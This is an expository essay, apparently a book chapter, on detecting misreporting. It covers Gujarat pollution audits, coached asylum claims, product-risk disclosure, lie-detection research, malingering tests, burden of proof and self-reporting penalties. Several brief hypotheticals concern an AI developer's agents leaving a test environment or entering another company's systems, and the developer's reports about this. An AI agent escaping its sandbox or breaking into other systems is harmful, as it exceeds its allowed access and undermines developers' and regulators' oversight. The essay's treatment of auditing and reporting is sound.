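Ordinary auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the rechecks found that 59% did. The auditors also reported too few very low readings. An auditor who has not measured anything can write down a figure just inside the limit for any plant, clean or dirty, and that figure is less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

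Across all the pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the estimate depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest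 penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an accurate report, while plants slightly above it had little reason to spend money on complying.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the change in pay mattered. But the reforms support each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor even with rechecks.

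### Fitting the account to the accepted story

Under the UN Refugee Convention, a refugee must fear persecution for reasons of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Someone who fled poverty or a violent creditor therefore has a reason to tell a different story that fits one of these grounds.

In 1996 the US Congress declared that a forced abortion or sterilisation counted as persecution for political opinion. This protected people whom China's family-planning officials had harmed, but other applicants could also learn from it which story would work. In December 2012, federal prosecutors in New York charged 26 people, including six lawyers, over schemes to produce false asylum claims for Chinese clients. Writers supplied stories of forced abortions or of persecution for Christianity or Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. A church employee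 taught clients enough doctrine to get through an interview. NPR reported in 2018 that more than 3,500 people had won asylum with help from lawyers, interpreters and others who were eventually convicted.

These convictions prove that coaching exists, but they don't show how common it is, or that every client of a dishonest adviser had a false claim. People with good claims may also take bad advice. Suketu Mehta's *The Asylum Seeker* (*The New Yorker*, 2011) describes an African woman who had reasons to fear going home but added a rape that had not happened, because she believed her real experiences would not be enough. If officials come to expect a certain kind of horror, a truthful claimant whose story is milder or stranger has a reason to change it.

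True accounts can be similar without coaching, so similarity alone does not prove that claimants were coached. If soldiers attack ten villages in the same way, the survivors will tell much the same story. Two claimants may also have used the same interpreter, who gives every client the same phrases, or the same lawyer, who puts true facts into a standard form. Legitimate preparation can also make accounts similar, since a good lawyer explains which details are legally relevant.

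Similarity to other accounts should count less against a claim when it is common among true accounts. Suppose an official considers a claim equally likely to be true or false, and 80% of false claims follow a familiar pattern. If 5% of true claims also follow it, a claim that fits the pattern has about a 6% chance of being true. If 40% do, because many people fled the same campaign of violence, the chance is one in three. An official who regards wrongly rejecting a claim as ten times as bad as wrongly accepting one should accept any claim with more than about a 9% chance of being true, so she should accept the claim in the second case but not the first.

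In *Matter of R-K-K-* (2015), the Board of Immigration Appeals allowed American immigration judges to count it against an applicant that his statement is strikingly similar to another applicant's. The judge must first tell the applicant about the similarities, let him explain them, and consider the rest of the evidence. This lets an honest applicant explain, for example, that his brother used the same translator, but a well-coached applicant may also have prepared an explanation.

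### Not finding out

A company that must disclose the hazards it knows about has a reason not to look for them.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell compare a duty to disclose with a rule that lets companies stay silent. They conclude that consumers may sometimes learn more when companies have the right to hide bad results. They build on an idea from Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), that silence is ambiguous if outsiders don't know whether a company has any information to disclose.

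In an invented example, a company can sell a product to a million people, whose valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $100. The product costs nothing to make. It is equally likely to be harmless or to cause each buyer $40 of harm, and a $1.2 million test would reveal which. If the company charges the most profitable price in each case, it earns $25 million when buyers know the product is harmless, $9 million when they know it is harmful, and $16 million when nobody knows.

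Under a duty to disclose, a company that tests earns either $25 million or $9 million. That averages $17 million, or $15.8 million after paying for the test. A company that doesn't test earns $16 million, because buyers assume it would have disclosed any result it had and so don't hold its silence against it. So no company tests, and there are no results to disclose.

If disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish a good result and hide a bad one. While few companies test, buyers have little suspicion of those that publish nothing, so testing brings in an average of about $20.5 million before costs. Companies therefore start testing, and as more do, buyers become more suspicious. Eventually every company tests, and buyers assume that any company that publishes nothing has found harm. A company that skipped the test would then earn only $9 million.

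In this example, buyers learn the truth about every product even though nobody has to disclose anything. The information is worth $1.5 million per product to the company and its buyers together, which justifies the cost of the test. But if the test cost $3 million, companies would still run it under voluntary disclosure, even though that is twice what the information is worth. The duty to disclose would then be better because it would discourage testing.

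In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers can't observe testing costs, which differ between companies, so they can't tell whether a silent company found testing too expensive or got a bad result. Some harmful products therefore escape notice. Voluntary disclosure can be better or worse overall than mandatory disclosure, depending on whether the extra good news that companies discover and publish outweighs the bad news they hide.

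Requiring companies to disclose information is still clearly better if they already have it or would need to collect it anyway to run their business. Like the unravelling argument, the model assumes that companies can't fake a good result.

Polinsky and Shavell say that requiring the test as well as the disclosure would solve this problem if regulators could control testing perfectly, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. US rules at the time of their paper required bicycle manufacturers to test the brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic. A manufacturer could pass every required test and truthfully report that it knew of no problem with heavier riders or toxic smoke.

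Strict liability can reduce the problem by making companies compensate injured customers no matter how careful the companies were. In the model, buyers then don't need to know about the risk, and the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference. This holds only if customers are fully compensated, which is hard to achieve when a product kills someone or its maker goes bankrupt.

### Drifting towards the favourable answer

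Some people misreport in their own favour without trying to deceive. Many facts are doubtful, and a person who resolves each doubt in the way that suits them can give a very misleading account while believing all of it.

To claim a child, a taxpayer had to provide more than half of the child's support. Divorced parents who each remembered the rent, shoes and dentist's bills they paid could both sincerely believe they met this test. The IRS could use the child's Social Security number to detect that both had claimed the child, but not to determine whose claim was correct. Even after the Social Security number requirement took effect, failing the support test was the most common reason the IRS disallowed a dependant.

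Measurements can drift in the same way. Suppose a plant's true pollution level is 160, the limit is 150, and individual readings vary around the true level with a standard deviation of 20. A single reading will fall below the limit about 31% of the time. If the technician assumes that a high reading is a fluke and measures again, taking up to three readings in total and stopping at the first one below the limit, the plant will pass about 67% of the time, and every number in the report will be a real measurement.

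A penalty for knowingly making false statements would not stop the technician, who hasn't made any. Fixing the number of readings in advance and requiring the plant to report them all would help more. Requesting the underlying facts also helps, since each parent has less room for self-serving judgement when listing the rent and the dentist's bills than when stating who paid more than half.

Accidental errors should fall on both sides, so if taxpayers' mistakes cost them money as often as they save it, confusion is a plausible explanation. If nearly all the mistakes save money, self-interest is probably involved. Researchers still can't always tell whether the taxpayers misreported deliberately or drifted into it without realizing, because both produce errors in the same direction.

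Sometimes other evidence shows whether a false report was a lie or self-deception. Nobody records 45,000 identical interviews in one day by accident, and an auditor who charges too little to cover the laboratory fees knows that he hasn't paid them. In less extreme cases, the distinction may matter more for punishment than for prevention. Psychologists such as Max Bazerman have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests can't remain impartial, however honest they try to be. Paying auditors from a central fund should help in either case.

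### Finding lies without finding liars

It is easy to see that some students lied about a die roll, even though nobody can tell which ones. Researchers apply the same reasoning to real rules by estimating what the reports would look like if everyone were honest, comparing that with the actual reports, and treating the excess as misreporting.

| Suspicious group | Actual share | Expected share if honest | Part of the group that is excess |
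|---|---|---|---|
| Students who reported the best-paid die roll | 35% | 17% | 52% |
| Taxpayers who lost a dependant in 1987 | 20.3% | 14.0% | 31% |
| Particulate readings just under Gujarat's limit | 73% | 19% | 74% |

The last column is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group misreported. Of the taxpayers who lost a dependant in 1987, about 31% did so because of the new requirement, while 69% probably had ordinary reasons, such as a child who had grown up. If the IRS had fined them all, it would have punished about two innocent families for every guilty one. A larger sample would make the 31% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which families were guilty.

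Extra details can narrow the search. Losing seven dependants in a year is unusual, unlike losing one. In Colombia, Camacho and Conover could connect identical answers to a particular municipality and day, and for the 45,000 interviews, also to the same supervisor and data-entry staff. Investigators can use these statistics to decide where to look for other evidence against individuals.

The estimate is only as reliable as the comparison with honest reports. A cluster of readings just below a legal limit may be innocent, since a plant that wants to comply as cheaply as possible will cut its pollution only to just below the limit. In Gujarat, rechecks ruled this out. For comparison, Colombia had household surveys that no official had a reason to falsify, and the American researchers had other tax years. Asylum officials have no comparison as good. To work out how similar true accounts should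 be, they would need accounts of the same events from people who had nothing to gain by telling them.

Reporters can also learn what the statisticians look for. Auditors who invent readings can spread them out more once they know that a cluster just under the limit looks suspicious. The method therefore works best on reports made before anyone knew about it, or when the reports are compared with a source that reporters can't influence, such as an unannounced recheck.

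## How judges decide whether to believe an account

A statistician can show that a third of the reports in a group are false without knowing which ones, but a juror or an asylum official has to decide whether to believe one person's account, often with little to go on except the story and how the person tells it.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which 24,483 people tried to tell whether someone was lying, without special training or equipment. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 strangers, who spoke for a little under a minute. Across all the experiments, people classified an average of 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they were more inclined to believe people than to doubt them.

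### Why disbelief proves so little

Most of these experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths, which makes the judges look more useful than they would be where lies are less common. Suppose an official hears 1,000 accounts, of which 200 are false. At the average rates, she will disbelieve 94 of the false ones (47%) and 312 of the true ones (39%). Only 94 of her 406 rejections, or about 23%, will be correct. Since 20% of all the accounts are false, her disbelief adds very little information. Her belief adds little too, because 82% of the accounts she believes will be true, compared with 80% of all accounts. She will judge 58% of the accounts correctly, whereas she would judge 80% correctly if she believed every one.

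Such small changes will rarely justify a different decision. The asylum official with the 9% threshold should accept even the claims she disbelieves, because 77% of them are true. The regulator that needs to be 91% sure that a developer's all-clear is true should inspect even when it finds the developer convincing.

The calculation assumes that judges are equally trusting however common lying is. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) provides some support for this. In its three experiments, accuracy changed roughly linearly with the proportion of honest statements, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched. Outside the laboratory, officials may learn to expect lies and become more suspicious, but then they will also disbelieve more honest people.

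Professional experience doesn't seem to help much. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other supposed experts assessed the same statements as ordinary people, and the experts did no better. A few groups of assessors have scored as high as 73%, but others have scored as low as 31%, and the high scores are most likely due to luck in small samples.

Later research has not changed these findings much. *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026) tested adults aged 18 to 36 and 55 to 91 on videos of people describing a picture. Both groups scored around chance and overestimated how well they had done. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) returned to Bond and DePaulo's data to examine, among other things, the implications of the equal mix of lies and truths.

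Judges might fail to tell lies from truths because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared these explanations in four meta-analyses and concluded that making liars and truth tellers behave more differently would help more than teaching judges what to look for. Consistent with this, *I Told You So!* (2026) found that people with more accurate beliefs about the signs of lying were slightly better at recognising truths, but no better at recognising lies.

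The experiments also leave out the way people usually discover lies. When asked about a lie they uncovered, people rarely mention how the liar behaved. They typically found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. Someone judging an account that cannot be checked has to decide before any such evidence appears.

### Demeanour and consistency

American judges tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour and manner of testifying. This assumes that lying makes people anxious or ashamed, and that these feelings show. But in Bond and DePaulo's studies, people who watched silent videos of speakers correctly judged whether they were lying only 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who only listened and 54% for those who did both. People who read transcripts also did better than those who watched without sound.

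*The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 88 behavioural signs of lying, in which the typical sign was so weak that liars and truth tellers overlapped by 96%. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States introduced a $900 million programme that trained airport staff to look for 92 signs, but training of this kind has done little to improve people's ability to detect lies.

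Honest people, like liars, get nervous when a lot depends on being believed. Observers of silent videos judged 54% of speakers truthful when the speakers had no particular reason to care about being believed, but only 47% when they did. An asylum seeker who could be sent home to prison has more reason to be nervous than anyone in those experiments. Liars can also rehearse, and planned lies are somewhat harder to detect than spontaneous ones.

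Judges who distrust their impressions of a speaker may compare his statements instead. They assume that someone who remembers an event will describe it the same way each time, while someone who made it up will lose track of what he said. *Untested assumptions* reports that the most common rule of thumb among members of the Swedish Migration Board was to look for contradictions between different tellings. Experiments in *The Source of the Truth Bias* suggest that ordinary people, similarly, are inclined to believe a statement when it seems consistent with itself.

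Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) explain in *Verbal Lie Detection* that liars often keep their stories simple, partly so that they can repeat them without contradiction. Truth tellers leave out some of what they know the first time, so their later accounts contain new material. According to the Swedish psychologists Granhag and Leif Strömwall, liars repeat what they said last time, while truth tellers reconstruct the event from a memory that changes.

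Longer interviews make honest claimants more likely to contradict themselves. Suppose an official checks 20 details in two interviews, and an honest claimant has a 5% chance of answering each one differently the second time. The chance of at least one contradiction is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 40 details it rises to 87%. If a coached liar has memorised his story and slips on only 2% of details, his chance of a contradiction over 20 details is about 33%. In that case, a contradiction would be evidence of honesty. The percentages are invented, but they show why a judge needs to know how often honest people contradict themselves before she counts a contradiction against anyone. A contradiction is more informative when it is about something honest people rarely get wrong, such as whether a brother is alive.

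### Detail

The amount of detail in an account is a better guide. People who have lived through an event can usually describe what they saw and heard, where others were standing and what happened first. Someone inventing the event has to make these details up, and may not want to, since each one could expose the lie.

Psychologists have built scoring systems around this difference. German researchers developed Criteria-Based Content Analysis for children's testimony in sexual abuse cases. It has 19 criteria, including unexpected complications and corrections the speaker makes unprompted. Reality Monitoring, a simpler system, counts sensory details and details of time and place. On both, adult truth tellers score about 0.55 standard deviations higher than liars, according to Vrij and colleagues. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a judge using the best cutoff would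 classify about 61% of accounts correctly.

Police forces, armies and secret services around the world use a third system, Scientific Content Analysis. It treats changes of vocabulary as suspicious, such as when a speaker calls the same object a car and then a vehicle. Laboratory experiments have found no evidence that it works.

Verschuere and colleagues tested an easier method than any of these, telling people to ignore everything except how detailed a statement was. In one of their nine studies, four interviewers questioned 44 people, rated each account from 0 to 10 for detail and believed anyone who scored at least six. They correctly classified 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies. Among 1,000 accounts of which 200 are false, interviewers with these success rates would reject 134 false accounts and 72 true ones, so about 65% of their rejections would be correct, compared with 23% for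 unaided judges.

That was the best result, and accuracy in the other studies was as low as 59%. The researchers had told the liars to lie, usually about something as ordinary as a walk across campus. With more at stake, liars would have a stronger reason to add details, as Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge. A liar can also draw every detail from memory by describing a real journey he made on a different day.

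Honest accounts can also be vague. *Untested assumptions* describes research on asylum seekers with depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), who tended to remember the past in general terms rather than as specific events. A rule that counts detail in favor of an account therefore puts them at a disadvantage.

Interviewers can try to make honest and dishonest accounts easier to tell apart. They can ask people to draw while they talk, which helps them remember, or to tell the story backwards, which is harder for someone who is also maintaining a lie. They can also ask questions that a liar is unlikely to have prepared for, such as how he planned a trip. Vrij and colleagues report that such techniques raised observers' accuracy from 48% to 60% across 23 studies. But researchers are more likely to publish experiments that succeed, and Verschuere and colleagues cite a correction for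 this that lowers the 60% estimate to 55%. Most of the research also comes from a few laboratories, often those that invented the techniques.

### What someone could check

Galit Nahari and Aldert Vrij built an interview method, the verifiability approach, on the difference between details that can be checked and details that cannot. If a suspect says she was on the number 25 bus, the police can look for a camera or a passenger, but if she says she was alone in her kitchen, they have nothing to investigate. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* explains that a liar knows details make a story convincing but also that false details can expose him. He can avoid this risk by offering details that nobody can check.

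Across 14 studies, liars gave fewer checkable details than truth tellers, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference roughly doubled when interviewers asked people to include details that could be checked, because truth tellers had more to add. The verifiability approach, the theory behind these studies, also predicts that liars will give more uncheckable details, but *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* describes a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons that found no difference. A lack of checkable details is therefore a better sign of lying than the presence of uncheckable ones. Psychologists have since tried the approach on claims of illness, as in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*.

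The approach works only while liars think that somebody might check their accounts. If officials never telephone the witnesses, claimants will eventually learn that they can name anyone. A well-prepared liar can also create evidence, for example by taking the bus and keeping the ticket. Some honest people have nothing checkable to offer. A woman who left at night without her phone, and whose only witness is in prison, will score badly even if she is telling the truth.

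When a judge already has some evidence, it often helps to withhold it at first. Suppose the police have camera footage of a man collecting a package from a locker at the central station. If they show him the footage immediately, he can invent a story that explains it. If they first ask him to describe his day, an innocent man will probably mention the station, while a guilty one will tend to leave it out or deny having been there. The police then reveal what they know in stages, at first saying only that he recently visited the station. A guilty man who changes his story to fit each new fact will end up contradicting himself.

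In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues trained some Swedish police recruits to question mock suspects in this way. The trained recruits correctly identified 85% of liars and truth tellers, compared with 56% for untrained recruits. Vrij and colleagues cite a later analysis of eight studies in which truth tellers' statements matched the evidence better than liars' did, by about one standard deviation.

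The table puts the average results of these methods on the same scale, assuming that scores follow a bell curve, the cutoff is halfway between the two groups, and 20% of accounts are false.

| What the judge looks at | Difference between liars and truth tellers, in standard deviations | Accuracy | Chance that a rejected account is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical behavioural sign | 0.10 | 52% | 21% |
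| Checkable detail | 0.42 | 58% | 26% |
| Reality Monitoring score | 0.55 | 61% | 28% |
| Checkable detail, after asking for it | 0.80 | 66% | 32% |
| Fit with evidence the speaker hasn't seen | 1.06 | 70% | 37% |

Even with the strongest method, most rejected accounts would be true. A judge can lower that share by rejecting only the least convincing accounts, as the interviewers who used the six-point cutoff did, but she will then believe more lies.

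A liar who expects the police to withhold evidence can admit to everything they might know and give an innocent reason for it, or say very little. The method also requires having some evidence, so it can't help with an account that is wholly uncheckable. It suits partly checkable accounts, such as a developer's denial of a break-in at another company. A regulator that already had the other company's logs would learn more if, before revealing them, it asked the developer an open question about what its agents did that week. A mismatch would show that the answer was wrong, but not that anyone lied, since the executives who answered might not have known what their staff had seen.

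### Forced-choice tests

Some people claim they cannot do something. For example, a man says that a car accident destroyed his ability to form new memories. Nobody else can inspect his memory, but a psychologist can show him 50 pictures, then 50 pairs, each containing one of those pictures and a new one. For each pair, he must say which picture he saw before.

If he remembers nothing, he is guessing, and should get about 25 right. Someone who is pretending may deliberately choose wrong answers to look impaired. If he does this too often, he will score lower than guessing would produce, which shows that he knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

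A person who guesses has a one in two chance of being right on each pair, so the probability of exactly k correct answers is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 50, divided by 2⁵⁰. The probabilities for scores from 0 to 17 add up to about 1.6%, and those for scores from 0 to 18 add up to about 3.2%. Bad luck could therefore produce a score of 17 or lower, but such a score suggests that the man recognised the pictures.

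The chance that he is pretending is not necessarily 98%, because it depends on how many claimants pretend and how many of those score 17 or lower. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 claimants are pretending, and 50 of them score that low. If all 800 genuine claimants are guessing, about 13 of them will too. Then 50 of the 63 low scorers, or 79%, are pretending. The real figure may be higher, because most people with damaged memories still remember something and so do better than guessing.

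A score at or above chance proves much less than one below it. A man who knows how the test works can choose at random and score about 25 out of 50, as someone with no memory would. Psychologists therefore make the test much easier than it looks. On the Test of Memory Malingering, which Tom Tombaugh published in 1996, even people with serious brain injuries usually get at least 45 of the 50 pairs right, so 25 looks suspicious. But this stricter standard, unlike the below-chance one, depends on knowing how well genuine patients do, and it can wrongly implicate people with dementia.

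Forced-choice tests work because the psychologist knows the right answers and the claimant's choices provide the evidence. A test like this could not establish why a man left his country or whether he believes in God.

### Asylum

Asylum decisions have to be made without reliable tests. In the United States, the REAL ID Act of 2005 lists what an immigration judge may consider. As given in WomensLaw's *INA § 208 (8 USC § 1158)*, the list includes the applicant's demeanour, candour and responsiveness, how plausible her account is, and whether her written and spoken statements agree.

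Govinfo's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality* allows a judge to hold an inconsistency against an applicant whether or not it goes to the heart of her claim. Several appeals courts had previously required that it do so. The Act also says that an applicant is not presumed credible, except on appeal when the first judge made no explicit finding against her credibility. In an opinion published by FindLaw, a federal appeals court allowed a judge to rely on discrepancies that were not central to the claim, but only if he considered them in light of all the circumstances.

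The research gives little support to two of these factors. Demeanour is close to useless as a guide to honesty, and minor details are the ones honest people are most likely to change. Herlihy, Scragg and Turner showed the second point in 2002 by interviewing 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice about the same events. Britain had already admitted these refugees through a special programme, so they had nothing to gain by lying.

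*Untested assumptions* reports on a study in which people's accounts differed between interviews. Minor details changed more than central ones, and people with more symptoms of PTSD and a longer gap between interviews had more discrepancies. Officials who treat discrepancies as a sign of lying may therefore be most likely to disbelieve the people whom persecution has harmed most. The study shows that a discrepancy doesn't prove someone is lying, but officials can't use it to decide how much weight a discrepancy deserves, because it doesn't show how often liars contradict themselves.

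Doctors and lawyers see the same problem in individual cases. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers* describes a 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo who spoke of her traumatic experiences as if they had all happened within a few months, although her written statement spread them over several years. Some people leave out the worst events. *Refugee blues* reports that survivors of sexual violence found it harder to disclose personal information to British officials. A woman who first mentions a rape in her second interview may have invented it since the first, or may have needed that long to talk about it.

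Even a contradiction at the centre of a claim can be ambiguous. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, keeps a record of an American case in which a Chinese woman said she had belonged to an unofficial church. She said she had not been baptised because new members first had to attend for six to twelve months, but she also said she had attended for nineteen. The immigration judge did not believe her. She might have invented her membership, or her church might have been slow to baptise people, and nobody could tell which from her answers alone.

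The UN agency's handbook, first published in 1979, is more generous about gaps in the evidence. It puts the burden of proof on the applicant in principle but says the official shares the duty to find out the facts. Since refugees can rarely prove every part of their case, officials will often have to give them the benefit of the doubt. They should do so only after obtaining and checking all the available evidence, and only if they are satisfied that an applicant is generally credible. Her statements must be coherent and plausible, and must not contradict well-known facts.

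The handbook is only guidance, and American judges don't have to follow it. Its approach suits the serious harm of returning a refugee to persecution better than the American factors do. But the requirement of general credibility brings back much of the difficulty, because an official who doubts an applicant's credibility over a wrong date won't give the applicant the benefit of the doubt. A coached applicant with a tidy story may meet this requirement more easily than an honest one with a poor memory.

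### Testing sincerity instead of truth

No court can establish whether God exists, and the US Constitution prevents the government from deciding which religion is right. American courts therefore ask whether a person sincerely holds a religious belief, not whether the belief is true.

In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the Supreme Court separated the question of whether a religious claim is true from whether the person making it believes it. The Ballard family led a religious movement called I AM, and prosecutors accused them of using the mail to collect money through false claims, including that they could heal people whom doctors considered incurable. The trial judge told the jury to decide only whether the defendants believed their claims, not whether the claims were true. The Supreme Court agreed that the jury should not judge the truth of religious doctrines. "Men may believe what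 they cannot prove," wrote Justice William Douglas, who reasoned that members of any unpopular religion would be in danger if juries could convict people for preaching falsehoods.

Justice Robert Jackson, who dissented, doubted that jurors could separate whether a claim is true from whether the person making it believes it. People who find a claim incredible will also find it hard to accept that anyone sincerely believes it. This is a serious weakness, because the test then protects familiar religions better than strange ones, which need the protection more.

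A sincerity test spares the court from deciding whether a religious belief is true, but the court must still decide whether the person holds it, which it cannot check either. In practice, it looks at what the person has said and done. In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), a Jehovah's Witness claimed exemption from military service as a conscientious objector. The Supreme Court said the question was whether his objection was sincere, and that objective facts mattered only as evidence of this. He had earlier asked for a deferment as a farmer and promised to contribute to the war effort by producing more, but later said he could not assist the war even by farming. The Court held that the draft authorities could reasonably doubt his sincerity.

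Past behaviour is better evidence than a witness's manner, especially if it dates from before he had a reason to pretend. A man who spent years in a pacifist church before anyone tried to draft him has a record that a liar can't quickly acquire. But some people never think seriously about killing until the army calls them up, so a recent objection isn't necessarily false.

*United States v. Seeger* (1965) widened the beliefs that could qualify. Congress had limited the exemption to people whose objection came from religious training and belief, which it defined in terms of a Supreme Being. Daniel Seeger would not say whether he believed in God, but he opposed all war on ethical grounds. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour because his belief held a place in his life parallel to that of belief in God for others. Nobody disputed his sincerity. The judges avoided a religious test that an atheist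 could have passed by lying, but they also made it harder to use church membership or doctrine as evidence. After *Seeger*, more depended on how well an applicant could explain himself. This favours educated people, whether or not they are honest.

The draft law also reduced the temptation to lie. It sent objectors to do civilian work or noncombatant service, so a man whose false claim succeeded still had to do one or the other.

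### Who loses when the evidence is silent

Judges often still don't know whether an account is true after using the methods they have. The law then decides the case by the burden of proof, which means that the side carrying the burden loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. For example, an official who can't decide whether to believe an asylum seeker must turn the asylum seeker away if the burden is the asylum seeker's, but must let them stay if it is the government's.

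The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before a judge accepts it. It should depend on how harmful it would be to accept a false claim or reject a true one. The burden of proof should also depend on who can produce evidence, because that affects what a judge can learn when evidence is missing.

Suppose a refugee has no documents to support her story. If 80% of all claims are true, and documents are missing for 90% of honest claimants, since persecutors don't give their victims proof, and for 95% of dishonest ones, then her lack of documents lowers the chance that her claim is true only from 80% to about 79%, so it would be a mistake to hold it against her.

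Now suppose a large AI developer says that no agent left its test environment but produces no logs. An honest developer with good records would fail to produce them perhaps 5% of the time, while one with something to hide might fail 60% of the time. If 80% of such statements are true, the chance that this one is true falls to 25% when the logs are missing. These numbers are also invented, but the two cases do differ, because the developer decides what to record and keep, while the refugee often has no control over either.

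American asylum law puts the burden of proof on the applicant. In 2021 the government's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that credible testimony must also be persuasive and outweigh the other evidence. The court accepted that a judge who has not found an applicant dishonest can still decide against her. A judge may also require an applicant to support credible testimony with other evidence, but not with evidence she doesn't have and can't reasonably get.

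Who bears the burden of proof should depend on more than who has the records. A developer can show what its logs contain, but it can't prove that nothing happened outside them, and a small company may struggle to pay for the attempt. What the government wants to do also matters. A drug company asking for permission to sell a medicine must first show that it is safe and effective, but prosecutors who accuse the same company of fraud must prove it, because they are asking a court to punish someone.

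Missing records are a particular problem when the government has the burden of proof. American federal courts may let a jury assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party intended to keep them from the other side. Lawmakers can avoid the question of intent by requiring developers to keep logs. A regulator can then penalise a developer for not having them, without proving why they are missing or what they would have shown.

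## Ways to make honest reporting the better choice

Penalising a developer for missing logs discourages silence. A regulator can also encourage honesty by penalising a violation less when the company reports it than when inspectors find it. The hard part is deciding how much to reduce the penalty.

Suppose the full penalty is $1 million and a company that hides a violation has a 10% chance of detection. Hiding the violation costs $100,000 on average, so a company that cares only about averages will report it if the penalty for doing so is $100,000 or less. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, turned this into a general rule. A violator reports when

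r ≤ p × F

Here r is the penalty for a reported violation, while p and F are still the probability of detection and the full penalty.

A 90% discount for self-reporting doesn't make violations more attractive, because a violation that used to cost $100,000 on average now costs $100,000 for certain. If the regulator charged only $50,000, violators would still report, but breaking the rules would cost half as much and more companies would do it. The best penalty for a self-reported violation is therefore $100,000 or very slightly less.

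Suppose the regulator oversees 1,000 plants, 200 of which break the rules. It inspects 10% of the plants that haven't confessed, at $10,000 each.

| | No leniency | Leniency at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Violators who report | 0 | 200 |
| Plants inspected | 100 | 80 |
| Cost of inspections | $1 million | $800,000 |
| Violators the regulator knows about | 20 | 200 |
| Penalties collected | $20 million | $20 million |

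The regulator saves $200,000 and learns of 180 more violations, so it can have leaks repaired sooner. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a ruinous one. *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes, 2001) adds that companies that report have no reason to spend money on avoiding detection.

Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small. If the company above got 25% off for confessing, it would pay $750,000 to avoid an expected penalty of $100,000, so reporting would be foolish.

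### As detection gets harder

The penalty for a reported violation has to shrink along with the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Highest penalty a violator would report for | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | 50% |
| 10% | $100,000 | 90% |
| 1% | $10,000 | 99% |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | 99.9% |

If the chance of detection is 1%, a company that stays silent faces an expected penalty of only $10,000, so a regulator that wants reports can fine a company that reports itself at most $10,000. This low fine doesn't weaken deterrence, because the expected penalty was already that low. But leniency can't make up for poor detection.

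In practice, companies stop reporting before the chance of detection reaches zero, because reporting itself costs money. If lawyers and bad publicity cost a company $50,000, it won't report unless its expected penalty for silence is at least that much. With a $1 million penalty, the chance of detection must be at least 5%. Below that, the company stays silent even if the regulator promises not to fine it for what it reports. The regulator could pay for reports instead, but if it paid enough, companies could profit by breaking the rules and confessing.

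Leniency would make little difference to the developer that stood to lose $20 million from a delayed launch. Even if the whole $1 million penalty were forgiven, an honest answer would still cost the developer $20 million more than a false one, ignoring the risk that the false answer is exposed.

A larger full penalty would help in theory. At a 1% chance of detection, raising it to $10 million brings the expected penalty back to $100,000. If every violator then reported, the regulator would never have to impose the $10 million on a guilty company. But inspectors make mistakes, so the regulator might still impose it on innocent ones. Kaplow and Shavell note that in their model, once all the guilty have confessed, everyone punished for a false denial is innocent.

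### Violators who know they are safe

The discussion so far has assumed that every violator faces the same risk of being caught, but a company with 30 talkative employees is more likely to be caught than one with three discreet ones. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, found that when risks differ, the best scheme seeks reports from only some violators, often just those whose risk is high enough.

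Suppose half of violators have a 20% chance of detection and half have a 2% chance, and the full penalty is $1 million. If the penalty for those who report is $200,000, the high-risk violators will report but the others won't. A penalty of $20,000 will get everyone to report, but it also cuts the expected penalty for high-risk companies to a tenth of what it was, so the regulator loses most of its deterrence over the companies it was best able to catch.

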